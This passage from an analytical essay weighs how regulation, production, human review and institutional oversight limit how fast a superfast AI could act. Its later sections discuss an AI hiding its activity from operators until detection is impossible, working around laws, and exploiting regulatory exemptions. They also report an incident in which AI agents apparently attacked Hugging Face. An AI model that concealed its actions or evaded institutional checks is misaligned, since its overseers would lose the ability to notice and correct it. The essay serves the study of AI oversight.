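This is partly right for Moderna's vaccine. The company finished its first batch for trials on 7 February, 27 days after the genome was published. Testing whether the vaccine was safe and effective took most of the other 315 days. But nobody could have been sure how well it worked without a trial. CureVac, a German company, also made an RNA vaccine based on the spike protein, and its large trial in 2021 found it only 48% effective, against 94% for Moderna's. Newer variants of the virus were spreading during CureVac's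 trial, which may explain some of the gap.

### What better planning could have cut

Biology set a minimum time for each participant in Moderna's trial. Moderna gave the two doses 28 days apart and counted illnesses only from 14 days after the second, so nobody could contribute to the main result until 42 days after their first injection. Biology also limited how quickly the doses could be checked, because a standard sterility test takes 14 days to show whether any microbes grow.

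People had more choice over the design of the trial. Moderna gave the vaccine to half of about 30,000 volunteers and a placebo to the rest, then waited for people to catch the virus. By the final analysis 196 had fallen ill, 185 of them in the placebo group. Twice as many volunteers would have produced that many cases in roughly half the time, once the 42 days had passed. Enrolment took 12 weeks, partly because Moderna slowed it to recruit more people from minority groups. Researchers could also have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers, but many people objected on ethical grounds. The first study to infect volunteers with this virus began only in March 2021, in Britain.

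Better preparation could also have saved time. Moderna announced encouraging early results on 18 May, but its large trial began ten weeks later. Health authorities could have cut much of that delay by having trial plans, clinics and volunteers ready before the pandemic.

Production could have caused a much longer delay. The American government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so Moderna could start shipping as soon as it had authorisation. Supplies were still short for months, and the last states did not open vaccination to all adults until April 2021.

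The FDA's review took 18 days. Regulators could have moved somewhat faster, since Britain authorised Pfizer's similar vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States did.

A rough timetable can only suggest how much time all this could have saved. Suppose that making and checking the first doses took 42 days, as it did in reality, and a small safety trial took another 42. A much larger final trial would then need two weeks to enroll everyone, the necessary 42-day wait, and two more weeks to collect enough cases. With two days for design and a week for review, the total is 163 days, a little under half the real figure. Even on this schedule, designing the vaccine instantly would save only 1.2% of the time. The schedule also leaves out most of the safety follow-up, which is a drawback for a product meant for hundreds of millions of healthy people.

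A superfast mind could have helped far more by drawing up that timetable than by designing the vaccine, but somebody with authority would have had to accept the timetable.

### Faster work inside organisations

AI has sped up work in programming more than in any other field, so programming gives the best current evidence of what organisations do with faster output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

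Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases. People still had to review the changes, combine them and decide what to publish.

These figures fit Amdahl's law if writing code is about a quarter of the work behind a release. Making that quarter 17 times faster raises output 1.3-fold, and making it infinitely fast would raise output only 1.32-fold. The calculation is crude, because AI tools may use more lines to do the same job. Demirer and colleagues use a more detailed model and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which would make extra code a very poor substitute for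 more reviewing.

The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

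*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports another possible outcome from a study of one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and colleagues normally review it before accepting it.

The company was close to a best case, since it put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many newer projects, where the tools helped most. It still took ten months to reach the target. Output hardly changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

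Human review slowed the work for a time because reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company then relied increasingly on automated review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

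He and his colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later had to undo. This is somewhat reassuring, but that measure would miss hidden faults and code that nobody understands any more. If a superfast mind produced a thousand times as much work, its employer would feel far more pressure to stop checking the work.

### How many firms use AI at all

Most American firms do not yet face this problem. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later. If use grew by three percentage points every six months, half of all firms would use AI in about five years, though adoption rarely grows at a steady rate.

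Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 at 18%, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In Census data up to 9 August 2026, charted in Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, the share ranges from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, where it had previously asked only about producing goods or services, so the older, lower figures are not comparable with the newer ones. The survey also counts a firm that uses a chatbot once a fortnight the same as one whose operations depend on AI. Even so, most firms reported no use of AI years after capable systems became available for a few dollars a month, which is the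 slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### A pause on connecting to the grid

Texas is a recent case of an institution directly holding back AI. Data centres and other large new users of electricity have to apply to ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. Requests rose from 56 gigawatts in September 2024 to 205 about a year later, according to KSAT's *Explosion of data centers causes planning struggles for Texas power grid* (2025). ERCOT said developers were building faster than traditional planning could manage. But the chairman of the state's utility commission wanted the projects, and ERCOT was considering quicker connections for users who agreed to cut their consumption when power was short.

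By August 2026 the requests had reached 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the grid had ever met. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, and ERCOT stopped approving large data centres for connection. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

The environmental permits resumed in mid-November. But as of 28 November, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign that the pause on grid approvals had ended, and ERCOT's audit reports were not due until 10 December. Abbott lost his bid for re-election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

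The grid pause had by then lasted 117 days, or 320 subjective years for a mind with s = 1,000. Almost all of this was C, time that officials could have chosen to shorten, although building the power lines and generators would still have taken years. Much of the queue was also speculative. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put only 66 gigawatts in its firmest category.

A developer in a hurry had ways around the order. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that it might not cover the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generated all their own power. A superfast mind would presumably find such exemptions within seconds, but to power its own site it would still have to buy generators, and the wait for large gas turbines is much longer than the pause has been so far.

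### Whether the effects come early or all at once

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how such delays affect the course of AI. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% or 4% he gave as the recent rate. He therefore expects the economic effects to be enormous and obvious for several years before AI becomes powerful enough to transform everything quickly.

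His main reason is that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. If it is useful, people will invest heavily in it, so its value should rise steeply but without a sudden jump. He accepts that current AI takes a long time to deploy, but expects very powerful AI to take little time and the systems in between to take a moderate amount.

Yudkowsky replies that a slightly worse system may have hardly any economic effect, because using it would be illegal. In his view, regulation is the main cost of aircraft and medical technology, and many places prohibit building more houses. Perfect machine translation would not remove the other barriers to trade or to hiring people abroad. He expects ordinary growth to continue until an AI can bypass the bureaucracy, and he believes it would then probably kill everyone.

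He adds that a company able to end the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would approve the car a few years too late. People watching the economy would therefore have little warning.

Christiano answers that AI could still improve a great deal, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines. Some places might refuse to build these things, but he doubts that the whole world would. Yudkowsky is less confident that countries would differ. He points out that every developed country restricts immigration, although he thinks open borders would greatly increase world output.

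The Texas queue gives both Christiano and Yudkowsky some support. Companies asked for far more electricity than the state had ever used, well before any AI could transform the world by itself. Christiano expected this sort of physical investment. The governor then stopped the approvals with a single order, much as Yudkowsky would expect, but the order covered only one grid in one state. Programming also fits both accounts. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would improve steadily and speed up programmers' work. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated field such as programming.

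Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't settle much either, because Yudkowsky expects it and so do Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect nothing like his sudden ending. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view is hard to test in time because it predicts extraordinary events at the end and hardly anything unusual before then. They considered economic growth as a possible test. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true.

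Christiano also conceded that his forecast of steadily accelerating progress would be wrong if human gatekeepers always remained the main limit on AI research. He conceded too that progress could jump suddenly if people refused for some time to use AI to speed up that research, then changed their minds. Unlike F, C can disappear overnight when people reverse a decision, so a long period of slow deployment does not guarantee that later deployment will be slow.

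### Working through institutions or around them

A mind that obeys the law has to wait through both F and C. Ignoring the law may let it avoid much of C, but not F. Yudkowsky can therefore expect regulation to slow a vaccine for years and still think an AI could build molecular machines in a week, because his protein route needs nobody's approval.

Avoiding institutions has drawbacks, because they provide much of what a project needs. Moderna could not have recruited 30,000 volunteers through nearly a hundred clinics without contracts, insurance and public trust. A mind that needed factories, electricity and staff would usually get them fastest by paying for them openly, at least until it could make its own. If people discovered that it was breaking the law, they could switch it off or refuse to supply it.

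Secrecy is therefore very important to a mind that works around institutions. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious and wait, because its operators would notice the other 5%. If he is right, people could see a long record of good behaviour that ended as soon as the AI could hide everything. But a superfast mind would experience the wait as much longer than people would, which gives it a reason to act sooner if it cares about subjective time.

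An AI that ignored the rules would be faster than the equally capable, law-abiding one that Amodei imagines, so we can't infer much about how fast it could act from the pace of law-abiding systems.

### When oversight is too slow to restrain

Institutions may be too slow to hold a fast mind back, though the discussion so far has assumed that they would. Sandberg describes two kinds of gap that widen as computers get faster. Cybernetic gaps open when a system changes faster than its controllers can follow and correct it. Ethical gaps open when a system pursues its goals faster than people can work out what those goals ought to be.

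A controller that reacts late can make matters worse, as when a person steering a boat responds too slowly and turns too far one way, then too far the other. Texas arguably overcorrected in this way when it went from welcoming data centres to freezing all of them within ten months, though local opposition and an election also played a part. Even during the freeze, the state's environmental agency cleared some construction permits against the governor's order, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. After campaigners noticed, the agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review.

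Machines can sometimes do the overseeing. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes, and an automatic five-second pause in one important futures market helped stop the fall. Sandberg warns that such rules catch only the events their designers described in advance, so they can create a false sense of security. A pause also gives a fast mind more time to think than its overseers get. At s = 1,000,000, five seconds is about 58 subjective days. The pause helps only if it stops the mind from acting, and people can use it well only if they have already decided what to do.

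Some decisions need human judgement but leave very little time for it. Sandberg gives the example of nuclear missiles, which take about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi. Half an hour is just enough for leaders to talk to each other, but five minutes leaves hardly any time to find out whether a launch was an accident.

An incident in July 2026 shows how long people can take to discover what an AI has done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. That finding came a week after the attack ended, so no institution could have used it to restrain the agents during the attack. A week would be 19 subjective years for a mind with s = 1,000. OpenAI's agents were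 not such minds, and Hugging Face may have known about the attack before disclosing it. Speed was also not the only problem, because investigators had to work out who was responsible.

Governments could try to close the gap by slowing the machines. Sandberg notes that they can require delays, as some have proposed for stock markets to limit high-speed trading. A similar rule could make an AI wait for human approval before any action with serious consequences, which would lengthen C. The rule would work only if people could recognise those actions beforehand and reviewers had enough time to examine them. Sandberg also expects competition to weaken such limits. If the fastest company takes most of the profit, each company has a reason to spend less time on safety, and one that waits for approval may lose to one that does not.
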